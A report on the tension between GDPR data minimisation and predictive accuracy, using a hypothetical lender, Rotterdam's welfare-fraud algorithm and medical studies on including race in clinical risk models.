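# Data minimisation and predictive accuracy: whether to collect sensitive variables for algorithmic decisions

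## What data minimisation asks, and what a missing variable can cost

Data minimisation is the rule in European data protection law that an organisation may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. The rule can conflict with accuracy when an algorithm helps to decide on loans, benefits or medical treatment, because a model may make fewer mistakes if it has more facts about a person. For example, a lender might consider asking loan applicants whether they have separated from a partner in the past three years. The answer could explain a run of missed payments that would otherwise count against a reliable borrower. But it is also private, and a leak could endanger someone who has left a violent partner.

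In *The European Union general data protection regulation*, Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019) count data minimisation among the Fair Information Practices, principles for handling personal records that the United States set out in the 1970s. The EU adapted these principles in its Data Protection Directive of 1995 and carried them over into the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Hoofnagle and colleagues give the example of a pizza delivery service, which needs a customer's address but not their religion. A lender cannot separate useful questions from useless ones as easily, because almost any fact about a person's life may bear a little on whether they will repay.

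### From variables to a decision

A predictive model uses variables, each of which is one item of information about a person, such as age, income or the number of missed payments. To build a model, a lender, for example, marks each of its past loan records as repaid or defaulted. A training program then computes which variables are associated with default. Default is the "target variable" in the terminology of Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*.

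When a new applicant fills in the form, the model converts the answers into a score, such as an estimated 13% chance of default. The lender turns this score into a decision by setting a threshold, for instance refusing everyone above 10%. Some banks let an employee make the final decision. As Zuiderveen Borgesius notes, employees may simply follow the computer's advice, so an error in the score can still affect the applicant.

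The lender can make two kinds of error. It may refuse someone who would have repaid, which is a false positive because the model wrongly classified that person as a likely defaulter. It may also lend to someone who then defaults, which costs the lender money and can leave the borrower with a debt they cannot afford.

A missing variable affects both errors. In an invented example, 100 applicants have the same income and the same run of missed payments. Twenty of them missed the payments during a separation, and only one of those 20 would default on a new loan. Of the other 80, 12 would default. If the lender doesn't ask about separation, all 100 receive the same score of 13%. If it does ask, the 20 receive a score of 5% and the other 80 a score of 15%. Who gets a loan then depends on the lender's threshold.

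| Lender refuses above | Form asks about separation | Applicants refused | Of these, would have repaid | Defaults on loans granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | 100 | 87 | 0 |
| 10% | Yes | 80 | 68 | 1 |
| 14% | No | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| 14% | Yes | 80 | 68 | 1 |

At the stricter threshold, asking the question allows 19 reliable borrowers to get loans they would otherwise have been refused. At the looser one, the lender avoids 12 defaults, but 68 people who would have repaid are refused loans they would otherwise have received. The scores are equally well informed in both cases, so we can't tell from a claim that a variable "improves accuracy" whether applicants or the lender will benefit, or which applicants.

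### The three tests in Article 5

Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for "the purposes for which ...". The regulation does not define these terms further. The UK kept the same wording after it left the EU, and its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains each term in its guidance.

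Data are relevant if they have a rational link to the purpose. The ICO gives the example of a recruitment agency that sends every applicant a questionnaire with health questions meant for certain manual jobs. Those questions are irrelevant and excessive for someone applying for an office job. The lender's question about separation would probably pass this test, since a separation can explain missed payments.

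The requirement to limit data to what is necessary is harder to meet. An organisation should hold no more than it needs, and it may not collect facts just in case they become useful later. The preamble to the GDPR adds that an organisation should process personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve the purpose by other means, and *Principles of Data Protection*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, repeats this. The lender has at least two alternatives. It could ask whether a one-off event, now over, caused the missed payments, without requiring the applicant to name the event. It could also put the question only to people who have missed payments, which fits the ICO's advice to collect a fact only from the people for whom it matters.

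The adequacy requirement can favour collecting more data, because the data must be sufficient to fulfil the purpose properly. The ICO warns that data may be inadequate if an organisation makes decisions about someone based on "an incomplete understanding of the facts", and it accepts that an organisation may sometimes have to collect more than it first planned. A lender that refuses people over missed payments without giving them a chance to explain could arguably be collecting too little.

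Technical writing on data minimisation sometimes omits this lower limit. *SoK* (2025), a survey of data minimisation in machine learning, defines the principle as collecting only the data strictly necessary for a task, which sets only an upper limit. *Only What's Necessary* (2026), a paper on video surveillance, includes both limits and treats data as adequate when they are sufficient for the system to do its job. It also notes that machine-learning systems typically lack a direct, measurable way to verify that data are adequate, relevant or necessary.

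The lender's model will produce a score with or without the question, so the question is not necessary in the way an address is necessary to deliver a pizza. But it may be necessary to produce a score with fewer errors. Article 5 contains no figure for how few errors a purpose requires. The main guidance comes from court rulings on necessity, which a later section covers.

The lender cannot avoid the problem by describing its purpose loosely. Hoofnagle and colleagues explain that purposes such as "optimizing services" are too vague to be lawful. Under the related rule of purpose limitation, an organisation may not use data it collected for one stated purpose for an incompatible one. The duty to minimise also continues after an applicant has consented to the processing. The burden of proof lies with the lender because it is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process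 personal data.

### Sensitive data and costly data

In this report, a sensitive variable is one whose disclosure or use can harm a person or invite discrimination. The legal term "special categories of personal data" is narrower and covers the kinds of data that Article 9 of the GDPR protects most strictly, including health, ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation. A recent separation, a large debt or a childhood in foster care can be sensitive without being on that list.

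The distinction affects what lenders may ask. *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the EU's consumer credit law, requires them to assess whether a borrower can repay, using necessary and proportionate information on the person's income, expenses and "other financial and economic circumstances". That information "shall not include special categories of data". A lender therefore may not ask about depression or religion in this assessment, even if the answer would make the score more accurate. The ban does not cover separation from a partner. Whether separation counts as an economic circumstance is open to argument, since it affects a household's budget but is not itself a financial event.

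These rules apply from 20 November 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary of the act, *Consumer credits* (2023). Member states first have to write them into national law, and Spain had not done so by that date, the news site Qué! reported in *Ley de crédito al consumo* (2026).

The same law limits how long insurers that cover a loan may use a past cancer diagnosis. Each member state sets the period, up to 15 years after the end of treatment. After that, insurers must do without the variable, even if it still has some predictive value.

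The wider rules on special categories may change as well. In October 2026 the member states' governments agreed a negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White, 2026) reports that under this position developers could use sensitive data to train AI models, subject to new safeguards. The European Parliament had not then settled its own position.

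A variable's sensitivity is different from its cost, which is the money, time or effort needed to obtain it. A tick-box for religion takes almost no effort to fill in, but the answer is highly sensitive. Certified translations of three years of payslips may be expensive and reveal little that the lender does not already know. A medical test can be both costly and sensitive, and so can an intrusive interview, which takes an hour and may distress the person even if the interviewer destroys the notes the same day.

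The two burdens also fall at different times. Everyone who takes the test or sits through the interview bears the burden of collection immediately, while the harm from disclosure may come years later, affect only a few people, or never happen. Better security reduces the risk of a leak but doesn't make the interview shorter.

Developers already have techniques for dropping variables. In *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, Biega and Finck (2021) mention feature selection, which removes variables that contribute nothing to a model or make it worse. They add that developers adopted such techniques to improve models or save on data collection, not to comply with the law. A developer who weighs only predictive value against the price of collection will tend to keep a variable that is informative, cheap and sensitive, which is the kind of variable that brings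 data minimisation into conflict with predictive accuracy.

### What the question is worth

A simple sum gives a first idea of what the lender loses by not asking. All the figures are invented. The lender has 10,000 applicants. Without the question on separation it wrongly refuses 600 of them, and with the question it wrongly refuses 540. Suppose that a wrong refusal costs the applicant €2,000, perhaps because they have to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. The question then saves applicants 60 × €2,000 = €120,000. Divided among the 10,000 people who answer it, that is €12 each. In general:

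*value per person asked = (wrong refusals without the variable − wrong refusals with it) × cost of one wrong refusal ÷ number of people asked*

On this measure, asking the question is worthwhile if it costs the average applicant less than the break-even point of €12, counting the effort, the discomfort and the risk of later harm. A €50 medical test would exceed that limit. A tick-box takes a few seconds, so nearly the whole €12 can be set against the risk of disclosure. A 1% chance of a €1,200 harm has an expected cost of €12, as does a 0.1% chance of a €12,000 harm.

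The number of people asked matters as much as the number of errors. If the lender asks only 2,000 applicants with missed payments, and the same 60 people benefit, the value rises to €60 per person asked, and the other 8,000 applicants don't have to disclose this information. How much a real variable reduces errors has to be measured, and the results are in a later section.

The sum does not show who gains and who loses. The €12 is an average that no applicant receives. Sixty people avoid a loss of €2,000 each, while all 10,000 disclose something about their private lives, 9,940 of them with no better outcome. Even the 60 may be a net figure. If asking the question leads the lender to accept 200 reliable borrowers it would have refused, and to refuse 140 others who would also have repaid, the total is the same, but those 140 would have been better off if the lender had not asked. The sum also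 leaves out defaults, which may be the lender's main reason for asking.

The cost of misuse is even harder to estimate. A thief may steal the data, or an employee may look up an ex-partner. Biega and Finck add that an organisation with rich enough data about many people can infer facts about a person that nobody disclosed. This makes the consequences of processing hard to assess at the outset, when the lender has to design its form. The lender can estimate the €120,000 from its own records, but it has no comparable record of the harm. If it enters zero for lack of a better number, it will always decide to ask.

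The gain may also go to only one group. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants have recently separated, and that all 60 corrected refusals are among them. Wrong refusals in that group drop from 120 to 60, or from 12% of its members to 6%. Nothing changes for the other 9,000 applicants. The rate across all applicants falls from 6% to 5.4%, and a manager who sees only that average might reasonably conclude that the form doesn't need the question. The group-level gain, meaning the fall in a group's error rate when the model uses its members' group attributes, is 6 percentage points, ten times the overall fall. Biega and Finck cite studies of recommendation and personalisation systems in which limiting the data reduced overall accuracy only slightly but affected some users or demographic groups more than others.

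### Four positions

People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about what the lender should do. Some would leave the sensitive question off the form and accept the extra errors in exchange for privacy. Others would use the sensitive variable in decisions wherever it prevents enough wrong refusals, especially in a group for which the model otherwise performs poorly. A more limited proposal is audit-only use, in which the lender collects the sensitive data to test or correct its model but never uses it as an input when deciding on an applicant. A fourth option is to let applicants choose, so that they can disclose the information if they expect it to help them and withhold it if they do not.

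## The case for collecting less

People who want organisations to collect less data can accept that a sensitive variable sometimes makes decisions more accurate and still have other reasons to leave it out. An organisation that answers one of these reasons still has to answer the rest. All of them apply to a model that the Dutch city of Rotterdam began using in 2017 to decide which welfare recipients to investigate.

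### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people and re-examines some of them each year to check that they still qualify. The consulting firm Accenture helped the city build a model to choose whom to re-examine. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and its source code after public records requests and long negotiations, and they describe how it worked in *Methodology*.

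The city trained the model on people it had already investigated, with each record marked "fraud" or "no fraud", though the fraud label also covered honest mistakes. The model consisted of 500 decision trees, each of which sorted people by up to nine questions, such as whether the person was a woman. Each new tree corrected some of the errors of the earlier ones, and together they gave every recipient a score between 0 and 1. Each year the city investigated about 1,000 of the recipients with the highest scores. Some only had to show documents such as bank statements, while others had home visits in which investigators reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

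The model used 315 variables. About 20 concerned language, including which of 265 languages a person spoke. According to Global Voices' *Undertones*, the inputs also included the length of someone's last romantic relationship, how often they had emailed the city and whether they played sports. Some variables were caseworkers' opinions. In a case described on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's site, one caseworker noted that a woman's "clothing, makeup, and/or hairstyle are unsuitable for job application". The model registered only whether a free-text note existed, not what it meant, as El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues explain in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (2023).

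*Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) lists some of the sensitive variables and how heavily the model relied on each. The figures come from a letter by the city official then responsible for welfare and use a scale on which the most important variable scores 100.

| Variable | Rank out of 315 | Importance | Removed in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 | 100 | No |
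| Days excused from job applications for medical reasons | 13 | 13.82 | Yes |
| Length of current relationship | 14 | 12.44 | No |
| Mother's age at first childbirth | 16 | 11.17 | No |
| Being a woman | 19 | 9.90 | Yes |
| Psychological problems that hinder work | 28 | 7.33 | Yes |
| Number of past unmarried relationships | 174 | 0.45 | No |

The last row is the clearest case of over-collection. The city processed the number of unmarried relationships a person had been in, although the model barely used it.

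Rotterdam changed the selection of variables four times before it stopped using the model. The model's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Re-examining benefit recipients*, lists February 2022 as the end date. The city then worked on a successor, but abandoned it because it could not rule out bias from variables related to a person's origin, such as language skills. According to the same entry, the algorithm did not process age or health status, but the city's own list of variables includes age and several health variables.

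### Stored data can leak or acquire a new use

An organisation cannot lose data it never collected. Biega and Finck treat minimisation as a way to manage risk, and quote the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt on dangers that range from "hacking to unreliable inferences resulting in incorrect, wrongful, and potentially dangerous decisions".

Rotterdam leaked some of its data without being hacked. Citing privacy, the city refused to give Lighthouse Reports its model's training data and sent charts of each variable instead. The web file containing the charts also contained rows of the training data. The rows had no names, phone numbers or postcodes, but they described real welfare recipients. The city acknowledged the mistake and asked the journalists to delete the data. They kept the rows until publication because they needed them to test the model, so the leak also helped to expose the model's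 faults.

The risk of reuse is harder to notice because the data stay within the organisation. Rotterdam drew the variables for its fraud model from two of its own databases, one used to pay benefits and the other to help people back into work. A caseworker looking for a suitable job or course for a client might reasonably note that the client struggles with setbacks. In the fraud model, the same kind of note helped determine whom the city investigated.

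Shorter forms would have prevented only part of this, because the city had good reasons to record some of these facts. The city would also have had to keep the job-coaching records out of the fraud model, which is a matter of purpose limitation. Leaks and reuse are both reasons to collect less, but reuse is also a reason to set stricter limits on how an organisation uses data it legitimately holds.

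### Everyone is exposed so that a few decisions improve

Rotterdam fed hundreds of details about every recipient into the model, from mental health history to hobbies, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*. The city profiled about 30 people for each one it investigated.

When the city chose people at random, it found some irregularity in about 21% of cases. In its own evaluation, the city found the model 50% better than random selection. If that improvement applies to the 21%, 1,000 random checks would find 210 irregularities and 1,000 checks chosen by the model would find 315. By this rough estimate, the city would have profiled 30,000 people to find 105 more irregularities, or one more for every 286 people profiled. The true figure may differ, since the evaluation may have used another baseline.

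A random draw would have exposed fewer people, even if the city already had the data and did not need to ask new questions for the model. Investigators would have examined the files of only the 1,000 people drawn, not those of the other 29,000.

### People who depend on a benefit cannot freely refuse

A loan applicant who dislikes a question can try another lender, but a welfare recipient usually has nowhere else to go. Dutch law also obliges recipients to report changes in their finances and living situation. Biega and Finck doubt that consent is free when a person has no real alternative. They cite a 2013 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice held that consent could not justify taking fingerprints for passports, because people need a passport and cannot get one without giving fingerprints.

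Rotterdam relied on a welfare statute, not on consent, so the ruling does not show that its model was unlawful. The moral argument still applies, because when people have to answer to pay their rent, answering is not evidence that they accept what the city does with their answers. Recipients also could not object to the model's role, because they could not see it. Rotterdam's audit office, the Rekenkamer Rotterdam, concluded in *gekleurde technologie* (2021) that people could not get a clear view of how the algorithm had contributed to their invitation. The organisation therefore has to restrain itself when people can neither refuse nor object.

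### One person's consent does not cover another

Even freely given consent does not fully protect people, because a model can infer things about them from data that others have supplied. The interest at stake is called "predictive privacy" in one data ethics argument, which includes an example from the United States. Some retailers there recorded what customers bought and trained models on the earlier purchases of those who later bought baby products. The models could then identify other customers as probably pregnant from their ordinary shopping, so the retailers could send them relevant advertisements.

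The customers in the training data may have agreed to share their purchases, and the retailer could have removed their names or deleted their records after training the model. None of this stops the retailer from using the model to infer that the next customer is pregnant, even though she agreed to share only her purchases.

The retailer also infers something about an individual from facts about a group. Suppose 60% of past customers with a certain shopping pattern were pregnant. To act on this, the retailer has to treat a new customer with that pattern as if she were pregnant, though she may be like the other 40%. On this view, an organisation violates someone's predictive privacy if it predicts sensitive information about them, without their knowledge or against their will, from data about many other people, and the prediction leads to decisions that affect anyone's well-being or freedom.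 The prediction need not be correct, since a wrong one can do as much harm.

Rotterdam's model made such judgments about young people from very little data. People under 27 made up about 7% of the city's welfare recipients, so a representative training set would have included about 880 of them, but the actual set included 52. Yet age was the most important variable, and younger people got higher scores. A 25-year-old's chance of being investigated therefore depended on data from a few dozen people of similar age and on whatever pattern the model extrapolated from older people.

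If data about some people affect decisions about others, then everyone who might be assessed using a model should have some say in what data an organisation may train it on. This argument calls for limits on how organisations apply a trained model to people, as well as on what they collect. A lender that asks an applicant very little may still infer the rest, as a later section explains. The argument does not justify banning all such models, since doctors also use data about past patients to warn new ones that smoking is linked to cancer.

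### Some facts should not count against a person

A fact can predict an outcome and still be an unfair reason to treat someone worse. Depression might make a person more likely to miss a paperwork deadline, but many people would think it wrong for a city to investigate someone because they are depressed.

Lighthouse Reports tested which variables counted against people in Rotterdam by making two copies of the training data, one with everyone recorded as a man and the other with everyone recorded as a woman. All other variables stayed the same. The journalists ran both copies through the model and compared how many people scored above the high-risk cut-off, which marked the top tenth of scores in the original data. They repeated this for the other variables and for combinations of them.

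Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be in the high-risk group. People with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be in it as people with good Dutch, and a migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man. Parents were over-represented by a factor of 1.7 in the original data, but the factor was only 1.09 when the journalists changed the data to give everyone one child and left everything else the same. Most of the difference came from other variables that tend to go with having children.

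These tests show what raised a score, but not whether the model was wrong more often about women or migrants, because the city withheld the records of who had actually broken the rules. The moral argument does not depend on that information, since it applies even to accurate predictions.

Van Schie and colleagues argue that the model scored people mainly on who they were, because hardly any of its variables were direct causes of fraud. Some variables that raised the score recorded good reasons for missing an appointment or turning down work, such as illness or caring for a relative. In their view, the city was policing "aspects of life that people tend to have no choice about".

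Whether people choose a characteristic is a poor test for individual variables, though. El Aazani and colleagues were a five-member committee of academics, ombudsman staff and a city politician, convened by the non-profit Algorithm Audit. They point out that nobody chooses their age, yet welfare offices have good reason to consider it, for example when they exempt people above pension age from re-examination. People can choose where to live in principle, but often not in practice. The committee therefore judged 17 variables one by one. It accepted six, including age, missed appointments and type of household, and rejected 11, including postcode, gender, number of children, visits to a psychologist, low literacy and assertiveness. Its reasons for rejecting variables included the risk that they act as proxies for ethnicity, the subjectivity of caseworkers' ratings and the lack of any real link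 to whether a benefit is correct.

The city disputes that the model treated anyone as a suspect. In *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), a reply to a city councillor, Gemeente Rotterdam explains that a re-examination is a periodic interview, not a fraud investigation. An income consultant conducts it the same way whether the person was selected by the model or at random, and it often corrects errors before they grow into large debts. The committee accepts the formal distinction but adds that recipients can find the invitation stressful and experience it as an accusation. Conducting the interview fairly also doesn't resolve the complaint that the city chose people for it unfairly.

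### The collector has to show that it needs the data

Only the organisation can test what its model would lose without a variable. Advocates of minimisation therefore want the organisation to prove that it needs the data, as the GDPR requires.

The Rekenkamer found that Rotterdam did not evaluate whether its algorithms worked better than older methods. The model's code included a script to check whether people of a certain gender, age, district or relationship status were over-represented among high scores, but the city confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had not used the script. Amsterdam, by contrast, spent years trying to make its own model, Smart Check, unbiased (Lighthouse Reports, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*).

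Biega and Finck examine whether an organisation could meet this burden in systems that profile people or make decisions about them. They argue that minimisation and purpose limitation still make sense for such systems, partly because experiments show that many could work with much less data than they now use. Some lawyers and industry groups had argued that these systems need too much data, and reuse it too often, for either principle to make sense. Most of the difficulties Biega and Finck find are in applying the rules.

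Purpose limitation first requires an organisation to state in writing why it is collecting data, and a skilled lawyer can usually write a purpose that is specific enough. For a video service, "provide personalised video recommendations" would very likely be enough. The ban on incompatible later uses is a stronger constraint. For example, a shop that collects an address for billing cannot use it to recommend products by location.

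To minimise data, an organisation has to measure whether each variable improves performance. It must first decide what counts as better performance, and whether a variable has to improve results on average or for the person who supplies it. The result also depends on the algorithm, so a company that chooses a model that requires more data can claim to need more than a competitor with a simpler one.

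An organisation can also game the test. It might request ten variables and show that removing any one of them makes the model worse, without mentioning that a different set of four would have worked about as well. Biega and Finck warn that it may be impossible to establish whether the data an organisation keeps are the minimum.

They conclude that both principles "remain feasible albeit challenging". Removing one person's data from a trained model often takes a lot of computation. Regulators have too few resources to check what organisations do. Minimisation can also conflict with fairness, another principle in Article 5, and the GDPR does not rank the two.

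These problems matter most in close cases. Rotterdam's case was clear enough that the city did not need an advanced method to decide to leave out the number of past unmarried relationships.

### When the missing fact would have helped

The main objection to collecting less data is that the missing facts might have improved the decision. The separated borrower in the earlier example looks unreliable because the lender never asked about the separation. Rotterdam excused some people on medical grounds from applying for jobs, which it could hardly have done without recording something about their health. Its training data also included too few young people. Biega and Finck observe that an organisation may have to process more data about under-represented groups to treat them accurately and fairly.

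El Aazani and colleagues respond with the example of low literacy. People who read poorly are more likely to make mistakes on a benefit application, so low literacy has predictive value. The committee would give a city more freedom to use this variable to offer help or to study why some groups struggle with the forms, but would not let the city use it to select people for strict checks, where it could lead to discrimination by origin.

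The distinction is sensible, but it depends on the city keeping the two uses apart. Rotterdam's job-coaching records also existed to help people, and they ended up in the fraud model. Ranking people creates another difficulty, because if a city investigates the 1,000 people with the highest scores, any fact that moves one person off the list moves someone else onto it. Speaking good Dutch lowered a recipient's score, which made an investigation more likely for someone who spoke it poorly.

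The objection refutes one version of the argument about unfair facts. If recording an illness is the only way to excuse someone from a duty they cannot meet, it makes little sense to forbid the record. But the objection does not refute the narrower claim that the organisation may use the illness in the person's favour but not against them.

The risk of leaks and reuse also remains, because useful data can leak as easily as useless data, but a large enough benefit can outweigh it. The argument about exposing everyone is much weaker if the organisation asks only the people whom the answer could help. It still applies fully to a system like Rotterdam's, which profiled all recipients. The argument about refusal still counts against compulsory questions, but not against letting people volunteer a fact that they expect to help them. The argument about predictive privacy is largely unaffected, since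 a person who benefits from disclosing something cannot consent for the others whom the model will be used to judge.

The objection does not shift the burden of proof. An organisation that says it needs a sensitive fact to help people is also claiming necessity, and it can be asked for evidence. A city that wants to record low literacy for this reason should be able to show that it offers help with the forms and keeps the record out of its fraud checks.

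## The case for using sensitive variables in the decision

Sometimes a sensitive fact changes a person's risk, and a model that leaves it out estimates that risk inaccurately. For example, *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) estimated the risk of diabetes for people in the United States from their age and body mass index, then compared the estimates with how many had the disease. Across the whole sample, about 1% of people with an estimated risk of 1% had diabetes. Among Asian Americans with the same estimate, about 2% did. Among White Americans with an estimated risk of 2%, just under 1.5% had diabetes.

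US guidelines recommend screening above a risk of about 1.5%. A model that leaves out race would advise against screening for some Asian patients who are above that threshold and recommend it for some White patients who are below it. Such a model mostly reflects the risk of the largest group, so its worst errors tend to fall on minorities, whom designers often hope to protect by leaving race out.

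### A simulation of richer information

In *Informational Richness and its Impact on Algorithmic Fairness*, Di Bello and Gong use a computer simulation to make a more general argument. They use "informational richness" to mean how many of an outcome's actual causes a model takes into account. They compare two doctors, and call the one who checks every relevant symptom more conscientious than the one who diagnoses from a few.

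The researchers first simulated a population with two groups and gave each person 20 numerical attributes, which could stand for things like income or education. Eight of the attributes tended to differ between the groups and 12 did not. The program multiplied each attribute by a fixed weight, added up the results and assigned the outcome, such as defaulting on a loan, to everyone whose total passed a cut-off. The weights were the same for everyone and group membership was not one of the attributes, but one group still had more defaults because of the eight attributes that differed.

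Di Bello and Gong then put themselves in the position of a lender who sees people's attributes and outcomes but doesn't know the weights. They fitted a series of models, going from no attributes to all 20, and tested each on people outside the training data. They also changed the order in which they added attributes, cut the training data from 100,000 records to 100, and in some runs gave the model faulty versions of six attributes.

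With the large training set, the error fell as more attributes were added and reached zero with all 20. Predictive parity also improved. This fairness measure requires a model's predictions to be correct equally often in each group, so that, for instance, people flagged as likely defaulters default at the same rate in both.

Classification parity, which requires equal false positive and false negative rates across groups, behaved erratically, and the models achieved it only with no information or complete information. Deciding every loan by coin toss would also achieve it. Di Bello and Gong conclude that equal error rates deserve little weight because pursuing them can mean discarding useful information. They add that two people with the same attributes receive the same prediction whatever their group. A critic could answer that one group may have had fewer chances to earn a good income,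 and Di Bello and Gong accept that the link with historical injustice needs more study.

In the run most relevant to data minimisation, the model did not use the eight attributes that differed between the groups. With only the other 12, the group with more defaults had a lower false positive rate and a higher false negative rate. The pattern reversed when the model used all 20 attributes. If the outcome is a disease, a false negative is a sick person whom the model misses, so removing every attribute that differs between groups could leave more cases undetected in the sicker group.

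The simulation is a limited guide to real forms. Di Bello and Gong built the population, so they knew that each attribute mattered. A real lender doesn't know which attributes matter, and faulty ones did not improve accuracy in the simulation. The more attributes a model uses, the fewer people share any one combination of them, which makes estimates from small datasets unreliable. When Di Bello and Gong let chance partly determine the outcome, no model reached perfect accuracy, though models with more attributes still did better. They also note that collecting more information takes money and time and intrudes on privacy. Group membership was never an input, so the simulation supports asking about facts that differ between groups, such as health or income, more directly than it supports asking about ethnicity.

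### One threshold, four patients

Medical researchers have tested ethnicity itself as a predictor. Their results depend on the fact that a better estimate of risk helps a patient only if it changes what the doctor does.

Coots and colleagues put a value on such changes. They set the cost of a diabetes test at $100, including time off work, and the benefit of detecting the disease at 70 times as much, or $7,000. The expected value of testing someone is then:

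*risk of diabetes × $7,000 − $100*

This is positive when the risk is above 1 in 70, or about 1.43%, which is close to the recommended threshold. The four patients below are invented, but B and C resemble the Asian and White Americans in the opening example. We assume that the model with race gives the true risk.

| Patient | Risk without race | Risk with race | Tested without race | Tested with race | Gain from using race |
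|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4% | 0.8% | No | No | $0 |
| B | 1% | 2% | No | Yes | $40 |
| C | 2% | 1.4% | Yes | No | $2 |
| D | 4% | 6% | Yes | Yes | $0 |

The model without race has its largest error for patient D, at two percentage points, but D gets the test whether or not the model includes race. The advice for patient C changes, but at a risk of 1.4% the test is almost worth its cost, so skipping it saves only $2. A variable therefore affects the decision only for people near the threshold, and for most of them the two options are about equally good.

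The same thing happened in real data on about 18,000 adults from a federal health survey. Adding race left the recommendation unchanged for 84% of Asian, 93% of White, 96% of Hispanic and 97% of Black people. The average gain was $1.50 per person. It was nearly $8 for Asian people, $1.60 for White people and about five cents or less for Black and Hispanic people, even though the model without race had underestimated both of these groups' risk. The gain for Asian people works out at just under $50 for each of the 16% whose advice changed.

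By the break-even measure used for the lender's form, using the sensitive variable is worthwhile here only if its drawbacks, including any loss of trust in doctors, are valued at less than $1.50 per person. Coots and colleagues accept that some people could reasonably put the figure higher. They also point out that a small gain per person can be large across a population. For a million people, $1.50 each is $1.5 million.

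Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, repeated the exercise for three other diseases. They started with models doctors already use, which include race. To remove race, they calculated each person's risk as if they were White, Black, Hispanic and Asian in turn, then averaged the four results, giving more weight to groups more common among people with the same other risk factors. In the table, one unit of net benefit is the benefit of treating or screening one person who really needs it, before subtracting costs.

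| Decision | Risk threshold | Same recommendation with and without race | Net benefit without race, per 10,000 people | Extra net benefit with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statins against cardiovascular disease | 7.5% | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Preventive drugs against breast cancer | 1.67% | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| CT scan for lung cancer | 2.0% | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

No racial group gained more than 17 units per 10,000 people from including race in the model for any of the diseases. Even these figures may overstate the benefit, because Coots and colleagues assumed that the original models were accurate. They also removed race without replacing it, whereas the designers of a new model would probably add other variables to make up for the loss. But the gains could be larger if some groups benefit more than others from early treatment.

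### When there is not enough treatment for everyone

The gains are small partly because treatment is barely worthwhile for patients at the threshold. But if a clinic has to ration statins to the quarter of patients at highest risk, the threshold in these data rises from 7.5% to 12%. A patient just under 12% would clearly benefit from the drug but doesn't get it, so a wrong estimate does them more harm.

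Under this rationing, using race added about 80 units per 10,000 Black patients to a baseline of 533, a 15% improvement, by moving higher-risk Black patients up the list and lower-risk patients from other groups down. The case for using a sensitive variable is therefore much stronger for a scarce organ or a limited programme than for a test that anyone can have.

### When one group's records are worse

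A sensitive variable can also indicate how reliable a model's other inputs are. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) examines this for colorectal cancer risk. Doctors ask patients whether a relative has had the disease, because a family history usually means a higher risk. But a recorded "no" may only mean that the patient doesn't know or that nobody asked.

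The study followed 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74, most of them from community health centres in the southeastern United States and 69% of them Black. Black participants were less likely than White participants to report a family history (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely to say they didn't know (7.2% against 4.4%). Yet a slightly larger share of them developed the cancer within ten years. A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% among White participants, after controlling for age, but made almost no difference among Black participants.

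Zink and colleagues then built two models from age, sex, family history, past screening and habits such as smoking. The first left out race and estimated that a family history raised everyone's odds by 26%, which was too little for White participants and too much for Black participants. The second included race and let the effect of family history differ by race. It estimated that a family history raised the odds by 80% for White participants and 2% for Black participants, and it gave Black participants without a reported family history a higher starting risk.

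Adding race barely improved accuracy by the usual measure, which is how often a model gives a higher score to a person who develops cancer than to one who does not. The model without race did so in 60.6% of pairs and the model with race in 61.3%, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance. Among Black participants alone, the figure rose from 60.8% to 61.1%, which was statistically significant.

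The effect on who would be screened was larger. Black participants made up 66.1% of the half with the highest scores under the first model and 74.4% under the second. Race adjustment therefore gave Black participants higher priority in this case, although critics often fear it will do the opposite. Zink and colleagues warn that the result may not carry over to other diseases. They would also prefer collecting better family histories to permanently correcting for bad ones.

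### Equations that dropped race

American doctors have recently removed race from several widely used equations, and the results differ by organ. The best-known equation uses the level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. In one study, Black participants had more creatinine than White participants with the same kidney function. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* reports that the equation therefore included a correction for Black patients from 2000, and that several later studies found no benefit from it. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* puts the correction at about 16%. The correction made Black patients' kidneys look healthier, which could delay a diagnosis or a place on the transplant list.

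After an equation for estimating kidney function without race replaced one that included it, US transplant centres had to recalculate how long Black patients had been waiting. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, published in 2026, reports the effect at one centre. Of 274 eligible patients, 109 gained waiting time, an average of 2.7 years. Another 104 missed out on the correction because they lacked the necessary laboratory records.

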